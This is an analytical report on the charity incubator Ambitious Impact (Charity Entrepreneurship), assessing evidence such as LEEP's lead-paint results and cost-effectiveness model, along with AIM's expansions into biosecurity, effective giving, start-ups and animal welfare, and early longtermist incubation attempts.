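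The Global Accelerator Learning Initiative, which grew out of a database at Emory University, collects data on ventures that apply to accelerators, many of them ventures with social aims. It follows rejected applicants as well as accepted ones, so researchers have a comparison group that most accelerators lack. A difference in growth between the two groups could still come from either the programme or the selectors' skill in choosing stronger ventures.

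Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee used the Emory database to check how typical Start-Up Chile was. Its applicants were younger than average, and their businesses were newer and less likely to have raised money. The average founder was 30, and about half of the companies had a prototype or were building one. The study is therefore most relevant to very young ventures, but even these companies were further along than a CE participant is in the first week.

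Accelerator studies can show only a limited amount about CE. Researchers can check whether a company that Start-Up Chile rejected goes on to grow, but most people whom CE rejects have no charity to track, and many have no idea or co-founder either. CE also provides the idea, the partner, the training, access to money and its reputation together, so evidence about the training is of little use for judging the rest. In particular, it can't show whether founders do more good with an idea from AIM's researchers than with one of their own.

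### A study AIM could run

AIM already has much of the information for a better test. Its selection process produces scores and interview notes, and in every round some people only just miss a place. In 2020, Charity Entrepreneurship reported over 3,000 applications and thought many could, with support, lead to a charity at the top of its field. AIM could compare the ten best rejected applicants with the ten weakest accepted ones from each of its first ten cohorts, looking at what all 200 did in the three to five years after they applied. Much of this information is public, so the study could begin with web searches like those in the Chile study.

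The most useful result would be the share of rejected applicants who founded a charity anyway. If ten of the 100 did, the plausible range would be roughly 5% to 18%, which is narrow enough to rule out the second and third rows of the imaginary example for applicants near the cutoff. The jobs and donations of the other 90 would help estimate F. But the study could not measure the programme's total impact. If Savoie's guess of one really large charity in 25 is right, the accepted group would probably include one or two at most, so the result of the comparison would depend on chance.

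Applicants near the acceptance line may also differ from the strongest founders, who matter most and may be more likely to start a charity without help. AIM also refers promising rejected applicants to jobs at other charities. Some who would have founded something may take those jobs instead, which would make the comparison overstate how necessary the programme is. AIM could at least record whom it refers and to which employers. A better test would be to fill the last two or three places in each cohort by lottery among applicants whom staff can't separate, and to withhold referrals from those who lose.

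A second comparison would follow ideas instead of people. AIM recommended 12 ideas in the year to March 2025, and its annual report names the charities that came from six of them. A seventh idea, kangaroo care, led to First Embrace later that year. The report names no charity for the other five, which included cage-free campaigns in the Middle East and a livelihoods evaluator. AIM could check after a few years whether anyone else had taken up those five. If other organizations often did, AIM's charities may only be starting work a little earlier than others would have. If almost nobody did, the gaps AIM finds are probably real.

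Founders may have skipped the less attractive ideas, so the unused ones are not a fair sample. Other people might also take up an unused idea because they read AIM's report on it, in which case AIM's research would deserve part of the credit. Comparing countries for a single idea would avoid the first problem. AIM had suggested Pakistan and Mali for kangaroo care before Ansh chose India. Counting the hospitals in those two countries that have since adopted the treatment without an AIM charity would give some indication of what would have happened in Rajasthan without Ansh.

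## The record of the incubated policy charities

A policy charity tries to get a government to adopt or enforce a rule. This work is attractive because one good rule can protect a whole country for the price of a few salaries, but its impact is hard to judge because the government might have acted anyway. CE has launched several policy charities, including the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP). When Coefficient Giving asked Kagel about AIM's most successful charities, she named LEEP first.

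### From 23 cans of paint to 40 countries

Lead permanently damages children's cognitive development and causes heart disease later in life. Some manufacturers still add lead compounds to paint as bright pigments or to make it dry faster, and children take in the dust and flakes as the paint wears. CE named lead paint regulation one of its top ideas in August 2020, according to Wahl's *LEEP Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. LEEP started work that autumn.

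LEEP began its work in Malawi. According to its *Study Results*, the team and two local researchers visited more than 20 shops in three cities, bought 23 cans of household paint covering all the main brands, and had a University of Wisconsin laboratory test them. Several brands contained a lot of lead. Malawi already had a mandatory standard that allowed none, but the Malawi Bureau of Standards had never enforced it because officials didn't know that local paint contained lead. Officials called the results a "wake-up call" and promised in January 2021 to start enforcing it. By April they had confirmed that they would collect samples. CE counts this as LEEP's first policy change, about eight months after the charity started. It happened quickly partly because LEEP did not have to get a law passed.

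LEEP has since followed much the same steps elsewhere. It tests the paint on sale and shows the results to the government. It then helps officials draft a limit, usually the 90 parts per million (ppm) that the World Health Organization recommends, or enforce one they already have. It pays for workshops, trains factory inspectors and funds laboratory tests. Meanwhile, a paint technologist helps manufacturers find lead-free pigments and suppliers, and LEEP provides free samples. Later it buys paint from shops again to see what has changed.

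LEEP was working in three countries after its first year and nine after its second. According to LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026), it had paint programmes in 40 countries by the end of 2025, in areas that account for 76% of births in low- and middle-income countries. That year its staff grew from 18 to 43 and its spending tripled to $4.9 million. By July 2026, Kagel put the number of countries at over 40.

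By the end of 2025, seven countries had adopted limits on lead in paint with LEEP's support, five of them that year (Burundi, Liberia, Niger, Peru and Sierra Leone), but only one government was penalizing companies that broke the rules. In 20 countries, manufacturers with more than half of the lead paint market said they were taking steps to reformulate, but only Colombia had met LEEP's goal of 80%. The rest of the market usually consists of small firms that are hard to reach one by one.

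LEEP's *2024 in Review* (2025) reports fewer new regulations than planned, partly because ministers took longer than expected to sign them. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, however, officials drafted and validated a regulation within five months of the start of the first paint study.

### What LEEP found when it tested again

LEEP, unlike most advocacy groups, has physical measurements from before and after its work. In September 2023, it and the Bureau of Standards bought 20 more cans of paint in Malawi. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* put the market share of brands selling lead paint at about 24%, down from 67% in 2021. This 64% fall was larger than the 53% LEEP had projected.

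Most of the improvement came from Rainbow, which had about 45% of the market. It had sold a red paint with 17,000 ppm of lead, but LEEP could no longer detect any lead in its paints. Some smaller brands got worse. One brand's yellow paint went from 760 to 9,600 ppm, and a brand that was not in the first study had a yellow paint with 27,000 ppm. The percentages are approximate because the 2023 cans all came from one city and LEEP estimated the market shares by talking to manufacturers and sellers.

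Later tests in Malawi are harder to interpret. By the end of 2025, LEEP found that the brands still using lead ingredients had only 4% of the market. But the share of the market above the legal limit had risen from 35% in 2024 to 48%, because two large manufacturers had a contamination problem. Their paints were only 10 to 100 ppm over the limit, compared with thousands of ppm in 2021, so children are probably much safer than the 48% suggests. LEEP now gives a baseline of 89% for the share using lead ingredients, up from its earlier figure of 67%, although both come from the same 2021 study. It has probably changed how it counts, which makes the trend less certain.

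Pakistan matters more because it is much larger. LEEP's *Pakistan Follow-up Paint Study Results* (2025) reports that the market share of brands selling oil-based lead paint for homes fell from 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. LEEP and the national standards authority tested 119 cans from eight cities and found that 20 brands with 47% of the market had apparently stopped using lead. Most of the remaining lead paint comes from informal manufacturers, who have an estimated 34% of the market.

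The date on the second figure is slightly misleading. LEEP had earlier reported 58% for 2024 in a country it didn't name, almost certainly Pakistan. It then bought more cans, up to September 2025, only from manufacturers that had reformulated. This retesting can lower the total, but it would miss any other brand that had gone back to using lead. Even 58% would be a large fall in three years.

LEEP's estimates of how many children it protects mix these results with forecasts:

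| Estimate | Children | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi, March 2023 | 215,000 | Forecast from an early model |
| 13 countries, 2024 | 46.6 million by 2100 | Forecast, mostly before enforcement had begun |
| 40 countries, early 2026 | 97.8 million over 35 years | Forecast, if the programmes succeed |
| Malawi and Pakistan, early 2026 | About 8.5 million | Measured falls in lead paint on sale, plus a model of what would have happened otherwise |

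Kagel's figure of 50 million is close to the forecast for 13 countries, although she gave it alongside the total of over 40 countries. The best estimate of what LEEP has already achieved is the 8.5 million. More than 7.5 million of those children are in Pakistan, which leaves up to a million in Malawi. That is several times the original forecast, probably because LEEP's early model was based on cases of lead poisoning, while the newer one is based on children who would have been born into homes with lead paint.

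None of these studies tested the children's blood, so LEEP can show that shops sell less lead paint but has to model how much less lead the children absorb. Lead paint already on the walls also stays there, and LEEP assumed that the average Malawian home is repainted or replaced only once in 50 years. The Research Technical Assistance Center reports that, despite the progress on paint, lead exposure from other sources is still a pressing problem in Malawi.

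### How many years sooner

To turn a rule into a cost per DALY, LEEP has to estimate when the government would have acted without it. In its model for Malawi, LEEP (2021) calculated roughly this:

cost per DALY = (LEEP's costs + half of the government's costs) ÷ (children spared each year × years gained × harm per child × chance of success)

LEEP started from an estimate that 3.4 million Malawian children have lead poisoning. It divided this by 18 years of childhood to get about 189,000 new cases a year, and attributed 20% of them, or about 38,000, to paint. It put its own costs at $80,000 a year for five years and the government's at $75,000 a year for eight. It counted only half of the government's costs because it thought officials would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful. It put the chance of enforcement at 80%. It also converted lost earnings, which account for most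 of the harm, into DALYs. The benefits arrive 20 years later on average, so a 4% annual discount cuts their value by more than half.

The result was $14 per DALY, with a 90% range of $6 to $47. CE based its claim that LEEP was about 60 times as cost-effective as cash on this figure. LEEP's April 2021 version had given an average of $12. The updated model's average was $18, but LEEP switched to the median, $14. The cost per DALY rose mainly because the World Bank had raised its estimate of Malawian incomes, so each dollar of lost earnings was a smaller share of a year's income.

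LEEP assumed that enforcement would otherwise have started eight years later, and called this "a guess". If the true delay is four years, the cost rises to $21 per DALY, and if it is 12 years, the cost falls to $12. Halving the delay less than doubles the cost, because the government's extra spending also halves. The same arithmetic gives about $70 for a one-year delay, which would still meet AIM's usual threshold of around $100.

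The estimate is at least as sensitive to the share of children's lead exposure that comes from paint. LEEP found no data on this for poor countries, so it took an American estimate of 70% and reduced it to 20%. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* later put paint's share of the economic burden of lead at about 7.5%, with a range of 2% to 15%. It also found that American homes had historically contained 6 to 12 times as much lead as homes recently studied in some poorer countries. Using 7.5% in LEEP's model would raise the cost to roughly $35. LEEP could be wrong about both inputs and still have done well in Malawi. Combining the 7.5% share with a delay of one year gives about $180, which misses AIM's threshold but is still somewhat better than cash, even after GiveWell raised its estimate of the value of cash.

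The newer model for 13 countries gives an average of $4.49 per DALY, with a range of $0.78 to $12.93. LEEP describes this model as "mostly predictive" because most of the countries had not yet begun enforcement. LEEP put the total benefit at 900,000 DALYs, but its 2024 review gives 9.6 million for the same countries. The smaller number is consistent with the cost per DALY, since the model's total costs are about $4 million. LEEP now spends more than that each year, on three times as many countries and on other sources of lead, so $4.49 may no longer apply to its current work. Neither model subtracts the good that LEEP's donors and staff would have done elsewhere.

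### Who gets the credit for a rule

The evidence that LEEP caused the change in Malawi is unusually good. The Bureau's director of testing confirmed that monitoring had begun because of the paint study, officials had said beforehand that they would not act without evidence, and LEEP knew of nobody else working on the problem. But this evidence can't establish when someone else would have tested the paint. After the 2023 study, LEEP's *Lead Paint Levels Reducing in Malawi, New Study Shows* listed Malawi as one of 94 countries with controls on lead in paint, only ten of them in Africa. Most of those governments had acted without LEEP, but because so few were in Africa, a long delay in Malawi without LEEP is plausible.

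Credit is harder to assign when more organizations take part. In July 2023, LEEP gave a grant to SRADev Nigeria, a local environmental group, which held meetings and a workshop with officials. Nigeria's lead paint regulation became enforceable in March 2024. LEEP, SRADev and the officials may all have been necessary, so donors should not add together the credit each could claim.

LEEP has assumed a gain of five years in Pakistan, but the right number is probably falling as lead attracts more attention. In September 2024, UNICEF and the US aid agency USAID launched a partnership to end childhood lead poisoning by 2040, and LEEP is now one of six partners in a Bloomberg Philanthropies initiative on lead. Without LEEP, these groups might soon have reached many of the countries it now enters. But LEEP thinks its early results helped persuade donors that the problem was solvable. If so, it deserves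 some credit for these groups' work, though nobody has a good way to measure how much.

Because LEEP entered countries at different times, it could replace some of the guesswork by comparing how often governments adopted or enforced limits in countries where it was already working and in those it had not yet reached. LEEP chooses countries where it expects to succeed, which would bias the result, but the comparison would still be better evidence than an assumed five or eight years.

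### Targets with fewer advantages

LEEP had an easier task than most advocates. The science on lead was settled, and paint makers could buy lead-free ingredients at similar prices. All the Malawian manufacturers whose paint contained lead said they would switch if they could get such ingredients locally at a reasonable price. The trade association in Pakistan has urged its members to switch. LEEP could also repeat the work in many other countries, because studies had found lead paint on sale in 70 of 73 low- and middle-income countries. It could find out whether a country had a problem by testing a few dozen cans. In Botswana, every sample contained less than 100 ppm of lead, so LEEP moved on to other countries.

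Other sources of lead lack some of these advantages. The Lead-Acid Battery Recycling Initiative (LABRI) came out of CE's spring 2025 programme, after Jacobs (2025) investigated the idea for AIM in *Advocacy for used lead-acid battery recycling regulation*. Charity Entrepreneurship wrote at the launch that unsafe recycling causes up to 30% of lead poisoning worldwide. The science is much the same as for paint, but Manhart and Adjei explain in *Lead-Acid Battery Recycling in Selected African Settings* that cleaner plants cost more to build and run, and can lose their supply of old batteries to dirty competitors that offer higher prices. Paint makers who switch pigments face less of this problem. LABRI plans to give governments data and tools for better regulation, and it has no published results yet.

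The Radius Institute for Road Safety started in April 2025 with a seed grant of $132,000. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Radius Institute for Road Safety* argues for controlling speed because crashes kill 1.2 million people a year, a 5% cut in average speed can reduce fatal crashes by 30%, and only 35% of countries follow the World Health Organization's advice on speed. Radius planned to pilot policies locally before asking governments to adopt them nationally. The case for it is so far a forecast, but speeds are cheap to measure, so it should be able to tell fairly soon whether a pilot works. However, it has to change the behaviour of millions of drivers, while LEEP could reach nearly half of Malawi's paint market by persuading one company.

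Concentric Policies, from the 2023 programme, works on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks in Liberia and Guinea-Bissau. The main remedies, higher taxes and tighter rules on sale and packaging, are well known. In late 2024, it forecast that its projects would cost $18 to $51 per DALY averted and prevent almost 20,000 deaths. The lowest cost per DALY was for a tobacco control law in Guinea-Bissau, one of the few countries without one. By then, however, Liberia's public health bill had stalled in the Senate, and Guinea-Bissau had not implemented tax increases it passed in 2022. Almost no tobacco sold in Liberia was being taxed. Revenue from tobacco imports had fallen from over $3 million in 2013 to $6,000 in 2023, so a higher tax rate would achieve little without better collection.

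Concentric has reported one result. In Ambitious Impact's 2025 collection of updates, it said it had helped stop an executive order in Liberia that would have lowered alcohol and tobacco taxes. Counting only the effects of the alcohol taxes, it estimated a cost of $192 per DALY, about four times its highest forecast for the other projects. It took relatively little credit for its first year's results because the International Monetary Fund had been involved.

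RegFollower reports that Liberia approved higher duties on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks in March 2026, both to raise revenue and to improve public health. Concentric had been working there since late 2023 and may have contributed, but the government might have raised the duties anyway for the revenue. These industries can also fight regulation in a way that paint makers mostly haven't. The Global Tobacco Index (2023) found that Mongolia had made no progress in four years on protecting its health policies from tobacco companies.

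The Center for Effective Aid Policy had the hardest task of these charities. While it was open, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Center for Effective Aid Policy* suggested that the charity's work might improve how the Netherlands, Denmark and the UK spent aid. The founders first tried and failed to stop a cut to Sweden's aid budget. Later they met members of parliament from three countries in one month and drew almost 300 people to an event. Two Dutch parties also promised in their election programmes to send a larger share of aid to the poorest countries. But the founders' meetings never led to a motion or a pilot.

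In his account of the closure, the director of the Center for Effective Aid Policy wrote that hundreds or even thousands of charities were competing for the small part of each aid budget that governments could still redirect. He thought any group trying to influence aid spending should be able to explain why officials should listen to it instead of a large aid agency, and his team had no good answer. Neither founder had worked in development, which he thought mattered more for them than it would for a charity that has to master only one subject, such as tobacco or road safety. He also admitted that their written material was not good enough.

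The aid charity's director remained optimistic about aid projects with a clear problem, a clear solution and evidence that the people involved want the problem solved. LEEP had all three in Malawi within months, along with an official who confirmed what he would do and paint it could retest. The aid charity's political adviser thought that more time and better work could have succeeded in the Netherlands. After 19 months, the director had no comparable test to show which of them was right.

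## What happened when AIM took its method into other fields

AIM still believes in the aid charity's idea, and in April 2026 it began looking for people to try it again, this time people who had spent years inside a government aid agency. AIM has also tried versions of its method in biosecurity, fundraising, philanthropy and commercial start-ups, and is about to change the method again for animal charities. These trials are direct evidence of how well the method transfers, although most are too recent to show whether the new organizations do much good.

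| Trial | What founders start with | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity research, 2022–23 | A specified idea | One of the two recommended charities launched |
| Fundraising for effective charities, 2024 | An established model and a list of countries | Five organizations |
| Founding to Give, 2025–26 | Help with finding a business idea | 24 companies, then AIM ended the programme |
| Philanthropic organizations, 2026 | AIM's idea or their own | Apparently none published |
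| Specialist founder track, 2026 | One idea, fixed in advance | Too early |
| Animal-only round, 2027 | Mostly a problem without a solution | Not yet started |

### Ideas that wait for the right person

The second attempt at aid advocacy is part of a new specialist founder track. In the standard programme, participants choose among several ideas once they arrive. Ambitious Impact's *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program* (2026) instead invited people to apply to build one specific charity. Specialists get the same two months of training and the same chance to pitch for seed money. AIM expects to pair each specialist with a generalist, though it is open to a solo founder or two specialists.

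AIM thinks one early policy win on aid could avert DALYs for $60 to $314 each, and lists at least ten promising countries, including Japan and Spain. It blames the first charity's failure on its founders' lack of relationships inside the agencies they tried to influence. The director also blamed heavy competition for aid money, so better contacts alone may not be enough.

The track's other idea is to persuade governments and food companies to reduce the salt in processed food. AIM estimates that this would cost $1 per DALY in Indonesia, among the best figures it has modelled. Yet it offered the idea in five consecutive rounds and never found the right founders. AIM concludes that someone who first hears about salt policy during the programme is unlikely to build this charity. Participants may also have looked closely at the $1 estimate and not believed it. The first specialists were due to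 start in September 2026, so there has been little time for results.

### Biosecurity

CE had run into a shortage of suitable founders before. Its 2022 research covered "health security", which included natural and engineered pandemics as well as drug-resistant infections. A staff member, weeatquince (2023), explained this choice in a post in *CE*. CE's staff tended to doubt that anyone could identify the biggest future risks by speculating about technology, and to be sceptical of organizations with no clear way to measure their impact. Pandemics had precedents, and the team hoped to find ideas that would make a global catastrophe less likely and also improve health soon enough for a charity to measure it.

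The researchers listed about 150 interventions and 30 technologies and narrowed them down in stages, as AIM normally does. Because they had little data, they consulted more experts than usual, and at more stages. They also mapped the ways a charity might prevent or limit a pandemic and looked for ideas that would help in several of them. They modeled lives saved over the next 50 years, reasoning that measures that save many lives probably also reduce the most extreme risks.

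Weeatquince thought the ranking had gone fairly well, but admitted that this impression was not strong evidence. One reader, John Halstead, worried that the falling cost of gene synthesis might put biological weapons within many people's reach, a danger he considered much larger than other biological risks. Weeatquince replied that the team had not looked into it and might have missed something.

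The estimates were also weaker than usual. To model advocacy for new antibiotics, weeatquince assumed that a charity would raise the chance of a US law passing by 7.5 percentage points, and called this "guesswork". CE had more evidence for some other policies. It had found success rates of 48% in 84 case studies of road safety policy and 47% in 62 case studies of adding nutrients to food, and had scaled both down. Another reader, Ben Stewart, cited a study in which lobbying changed the odds by an average of only 0.05 points. He calculated that even a change of 0.03 points would give $35 per DALY, counting only the charity's costs. The idea would therefore look good even if the advocacy hardly worked, so the model is a poor guide to how much the advocacy would achieve.

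CE recommended this idea and one other, and weeatquince conceded that they had missed the sweet spot in opposite directions. The antibiotics charity was mainly about ordinary health. The other would discourage dual-use research, meaning well-intended science that could cause great harm through accident or misuse. Thompson (2023), in *CE*, proposed that the charity's founders work with universities and research funders on stricter guidelines, and expected policy to change once more academics agreed. CE had studied a dozen earlier attempts to make research safer, in fields from animal testing to human cloning. Experts mostly liked the idea but disagreed about whether it could succeed. Some warned that dangerous work might move elsewhere, or that campaigning might politicize the issue.

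CE estimated that such research would cause an expected 1.5 million or so deaths a year over the next 50 years, based on small chances of very bad events. It thought a successful charity might save a million lives over the same period. That is about 1.3% of the expected deaths, so CE was not assuming that the charity would transform science. But both numbers are close to guesses, and no charity could check them, because no one can count the pandemics that were prevented.

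A lack of money was probably not the obstacle. Open Philanthropy recommended a $250,000 grant to CE to incubate health security organizations, on top of support it had given in August 2022. The programme that followed in July and August 2023 launched four charities with a combined $583,000. Charity Entrepreneurship lists ARMoR, the antibiotics charity, with three founders and a $155,000 grant, but does not list the dual-use charity.

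AIM still advertises the idea on Charity Entrepreneurship's page *Preventing pandemic risks from dual-use research*, which calls for a respected scientist, such as a virologist, and a senior policy professional. (The line under the page's title describes the aid charity, apparently by mistake.) Few people fit that description, and those who do usually have good jobs already. Weeatquince had written that CE was unlikely to enter another field bordering on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival) until it saw how these charities fared. The more relevant of the two never started, so CE learned little about whether its method can produce a good charity of that kind.

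### Choosing a country instead of an intervention

The 2024 fundraising round had a much easier starting point because several effective giving initiatives already existed. These persuade people in one country or city to donate to charities that evaluators rate highly. Effektiv Spenden in Germany, for example, had moved about $35 million. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Effective Giving Incubation* therefore treated the model as proven and compared countries instead of interventions. It extrapolated from what existing groups had raised, using measures such as population and GDP. It judged how receptive each country might be from its ranking in a generosity survey, the size of its effective altruism community and interviews with people from there.

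AIM kept the eight weeks of training, the co-founder matching and the preference for generalists. The main addition was a partner, Giving What We Can, which helped design the programme and agreed to mentor the founders afterwards. New groups could also copy the websites, materials and donation systems of older ones. Effectief Geven in Belgium planned to borrow Dutch text from the Netherlands and French text from France.

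The round produced five organizations, one each in New York, Italy, Belgium, and India, and one in both France and French-speaking Switzerland. None chose Ireland, which AIM had ranked first. One reader had asked whether Ireland's unusual GDP figures explained its rank.

Four of the five organizations received seed grants of $83,000 to $95,000, roughly half what a typical CE charity raised that autumn. The fifth, Effectief Geven, relied on a wealthy donor. Their first targets ranged from $84,000 in nine months for Ellis Impact in New York to $1 million in a year for Mieux Donner in France (Ambitious Impact, 2024). Most had enough money for about nine months. Ellis Impact warned that relationships with rich donors can take longer than that to develop, so a sound organization might run out of money before it had any results.

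In its annual report to March 2025, Charity Entrepreneurship wrote that it did not expect any of the five to become a "standout 'unicorn'". It considered the round worthwhile and had always meant it as a one-off to fill a particular gap. The report does not include how much the five had raised. Donations are much easier to count than averted pandemics, so AIM should be able to report by now whether the five met their targets. It would still have to estimate how much their donors would have given to equally good charities anyway.

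AIM turned to donors again with a round for philanthropic organizations, planned for 2026. Ambitious Impact's *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* (2025) describes a plan to launch three to five organizations that would advise large donors, train grantmakers, run themed funds or produce entertaining material about giving. Savoie led the search for ideas and planned to test them on a small scale before recommending any. AIM planned to keep the same training and co-founder matching, and still thought generalists could do well. But because it knew less about this field, it also invited experienced people to apply with their own ideas, subject to a high bar. No list of organizations from the round seems to be public.

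### Companies whose founders give half away

Founding to Give was further from CE's usual work. In 2024 AIM invited people to start fast-growing companies and donate at least half of whatever they personally made above the first $1 million from selling them. AIM took no shares or board seats. Its model predicted average donations of $1 million per founder per year but a median of $130,000, so most of the expected value came from a few very large successes.

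AIM argued that it should run the programme because it knew how to find and match people, whereas many start-up incubators preferred teams that already had an idea. Over 12 weeks, the programme helped participants find a co-founder and test business ideas, but AIM did not research an intervention for each team. Teams then had to pitch to commercial investors or accelerators. Some readers doubted that AIM could add much in a field with so many start-up programmes. One was disappointed that AIM seemed to be ignoring companies that would never become huge but could do steady good while covering their costs.

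According to *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas and T.K., 2026), two cohorts attracted over 3,000 applications and produced 38 founders and 24 companies. The first cohort's companies included one that detects fraud in US health insurance and another that automates property management. Several founders went on to well-known accelerators, including Y Combinator. Readers in 2024 had been sceptical of a forecast that 40% would get into Y Combinator, and AIM didn't state how many did in its closing announcement.

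AIM announced in June 2026 that it would not run another round for now. It had been pleasantly surprised by the founders' quality, and none of the companies had existed long enough for anyone to judge the donations. Its reason was that the programme contained several promising models, each of which would work better alone, and that the best versions needed connections and skills AIM didn't have:

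- **Companies that do good directly.** AIM had become more optimistic about these, but found them mostly in a few fields, such as health and biotechnology, where doing good is also profitable. It thought an incubator should cover one such field, for example health care in India. Participants would then find co-founders more easily, and the incubator could introduce them to the right customers and investors.
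- **Companies that make money to give away.** AI had made the value of software companies harder to predict, and AIM now thought this path suited only founders with a very good fit who were building at the frontier of AI. The best programme would be in a place like San Francisco and launch hundreds of companies a year. Its ideal founders would also be giving up valuable alternatives.
- **Projects that earn some revenue but can't attract investors.** These need donations to start, so AIM wants to judge them by the same standard as charities. It plans to put promising ones through CE, which partly answers the reader who had complained in 2024.

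AIM had expected to spin the programme off as an independent organization, but it is now looking for other people to run versions of it.

The programme also produced an estimate of what founders would have done without it, which AIM has not published for its charities. In surveys before the programme, the median founder reported a 65% to 75% chance of starting something within three years anyway. But founders said they would have donated about 10% of their proceeds, rather than the 50% they pledged. With a 70% chance of founding anyway, the expected donation without AIM would be 7% of the proceeds of an equally successful company. AIM could then claim 43 of the 50 percentage points, or 86% of the donations, even though most of the companies would have existed without it.

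The answers are self-reported, and some founders may not keep the pledge. Still, the programme could break even fairly easily. Baas put the direct cost at about £260,000 per cohort. On the survey's figures, the extra donations would cover both cohorts if founders made about £1.2 million that counts towards the pledge. A charity incubator has no equivalent pledge to offset its costs if its founders would have started their charities anyway.

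### Problems without solutions

The animal-only round that begins on 1 February 2027 changes the method most. AIM used to launch two to four animal charities a year. Alexander and Boddy (2026) argue in *Why now might be the best time ever* that the movement has already worked hard on its best-evidenced ideas, especially campaigns to stop companies buying eggs from caged hens, and that too few new ideas are coming. They also report that money is less scarce. One fund for animal charities received more in six months than in the previous six years.

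AIM's researchers therefore set out to assess over 100 frontier problems and recommend a shortlist. AIM lists the main criteria:

- how much good a solution could do
- whether the economics allow a cost-effective solution
- how strong the underlying evidence is
- whether a founder would find allies, opposition that can be overcome, a formal market and rules that someone enforces
- whether several plausible solutions are already in view.

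One example is the killing of day-old male chicks, which egg producers have no use for. Machines can determine a chick's sex before it hatches, and European producers are adopting them after bans on the killing. The largest egg-producing regions still kill male chicks by the billion. A founder working on this in Asia would have to find out what might persuade producers to buy the machines. Other possibilities include a welfare organization for honeybees and grants for research into what matters most to young farmed fish.

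AIM compares this to investors backing a talented founder who has found a large problem that someone will pay to solve. The comparison is weaker for animals because they can't pay. Customers can reject a product that doesn't help them, but a farmer or donor may pay for something that does little for a chicken, so founders will need separate evidence that their solution improves the animals' lives.

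The core programme is the usual length, but AIM strongly recommends adding a stay in San Francisco, where founders can test their early ideas on people who know the movement. At the end, founders submit a plan for exploring the problem instead of a funding proposal. For the next three months, they keep their stipends and get a grant for costs such as flights and contractors while they compare possible theories of change. Seed funding is available from July, though founders who already know what to build can apply sooner. AIM thinks this is better than making founders write a budget for a plan they will soon abandon.

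Aaron Boddy, who co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project, is helping to run the round. His charity supplies producers in nine countries with equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter, and estimates that this reduces the suffering of 6.5 billion shrimp a year. Boddy had hardly thought about shrimp before he joined CE, so he is a good example of an outsider finding a solution. But he did it through the standard programme in 2021, without a separate exploration phase. His success makes the new design plausible but doesn't show that it is better than the old one. Applications closed in September 2026, and the round has no outcomes yet.

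### The parts AIM changed

When evidence was thin, AIM mainly changed what its research was meant to produce. In biosecurity, it still gave founders a specific plan but relied more on experts and theory to choose it. In philanthropy, it also let founders bring their own plans. In the animal round, it will mostly give founders a problem and pay them to look for a solution. Each change shifts more of the research from AIM's staff to the founders. The animal round also delays most funding decisions until donors know more.

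AIM also changed what it looks for in founders, depending on the field. It wants insiders for dual-use research, where a charity needs credibility with scientists, and for foreign aid, where it needs access to officials. For animal charities, it is trying to recruit people from business, science and policy who have never worked in the movement, because it thinks insiders keep using the same few approaches. An incubator entering a new field would have to decide whether access or new ideas are scarcer there before copying AIM's selection process.

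AIM kept co-founder matching and a short, intensive programme throughout. It has never tested a round without them, so the decision to keep them is better evidence of AIM's confidence in them than of their effect. Matching was harder in Founding to Give because participants wanted to build very different companies, and Baas and T.K. expect a programme confined to one industry to produce better matches. CE's standard programme largely avoids this problem by giving everyone the same short list of ideas. An incubator that drops the list needs another way to bring together people who want to work on the same thing.

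## Early attempts to incubate projects on AI and other long-term risks, 2020 to 2023

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship (LE) Project from April 2020 to May 2021 to find out how to get more organizations started on problems such as AI risk and pandemics. (Longtermists think that protecting people who will live far in the future is one of the most important things anyone can do now.) The project had no ranked list of ideas. In 2023 a team at Rethink Priorities came much closer to Charity Entrepreneurship's approach by ranking about 300 ideas before looking for founders. Together, the two efforts took about four and a half years of staff time and produced one organization that seems to exist today.

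### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Open Philanthropy granted the LE Project $680,000 in 2020, and the project spent about $300,000 before it closed. Its staff first looked for people who might want to found an organization. More than 250 people answered a survey in June 2020, and referrals brought the list to over 400 names. Fewer than 25 respondents had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. Interviews with 40 people in early 2021 had similar results, but most of them were survey respondents, so the interviews were hardly a separate check.

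Leung also advised three existing organizations that summer. They rated the sessions as very useful, but she stopped because she thought most of the discussions would have happened anyway and the organizations could have found help elsewhere. The team concluded that an incubator in this field should create organizations rather than speed up existing ones, because the few promising ones already had support.

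The closest thing to a CE programme was a fellowship in the autumn of 2020. Ten people worked on it for ten weeks, for about 16 hours a week. They arrived without a fixed idea and looked for one themselves, with weekly coaching and introductions to advisers. One dropped out, and the other nine ended up as two pairs and five people working alone. Each of these seven groups could pitch to four grantmakers for up to $100,000. Five did, and the grantmakers turned down two of them and made three offers:

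- $53,000 for Josh Jacobson to spend six months researching practical ways to protect people's lives and make them more productive, such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war
- $30,000 for a team to spend three months exploring how to bring more people into effective altruism
- $16,000 to help one person change careers

Only Jacobson's project went ahead. By comparison, about 85% of participants in CE's programme get funding for their first year, but these fellows had only about 160 hours each, roughly half of eight full-time weeks, and also had to find their ideas in that time. The panel had set aside more than $300,000, but the grantmakers did not fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work once the coaching ended. The staff later thought they had been too enthusiastic about the fellows themselves and had not pressed them enough on the limits of their expertise.

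In spring 2021 the team tried starting from ideas instead. It picked 15 from existing lists and found a "patron" for each, a respected person in the field who could advise a founder. Then it approached 50 possible founders. About 45 replied and 12 applied to lead a project, a very good response to someone else's idea. But a patron assessed candidates for only one of the 15 ideas. Most of the ideas began as one sentence to a few paragraphs, and several patrons lost interest as they discussed the details. Some ideas turned out to need a research project first, or to be several years too early. Patrons also wanted the founders to have continuing support, which the team couldn't promise because it didn't know how long it would exist.

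The project closed mainly because its staff left. One took another job in autumn 2020, one went to graduate school, and the third did not want to run it alone. They acknowledged that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

The staff came to think that both founders and ideas were scarce. Hundreds of junior people were interested, but the staff trusted very few of them to carry out an ambitious project in AI or biosecurity. They also found almost no ideas that were both worked out in detail and widely supported. Most of the experts they asked for top priorities said the best idea depended on who was available to do it. If the experts were right, CE's method would be hard to use in this field, because it relies on ranking ideas before the founders arrive.

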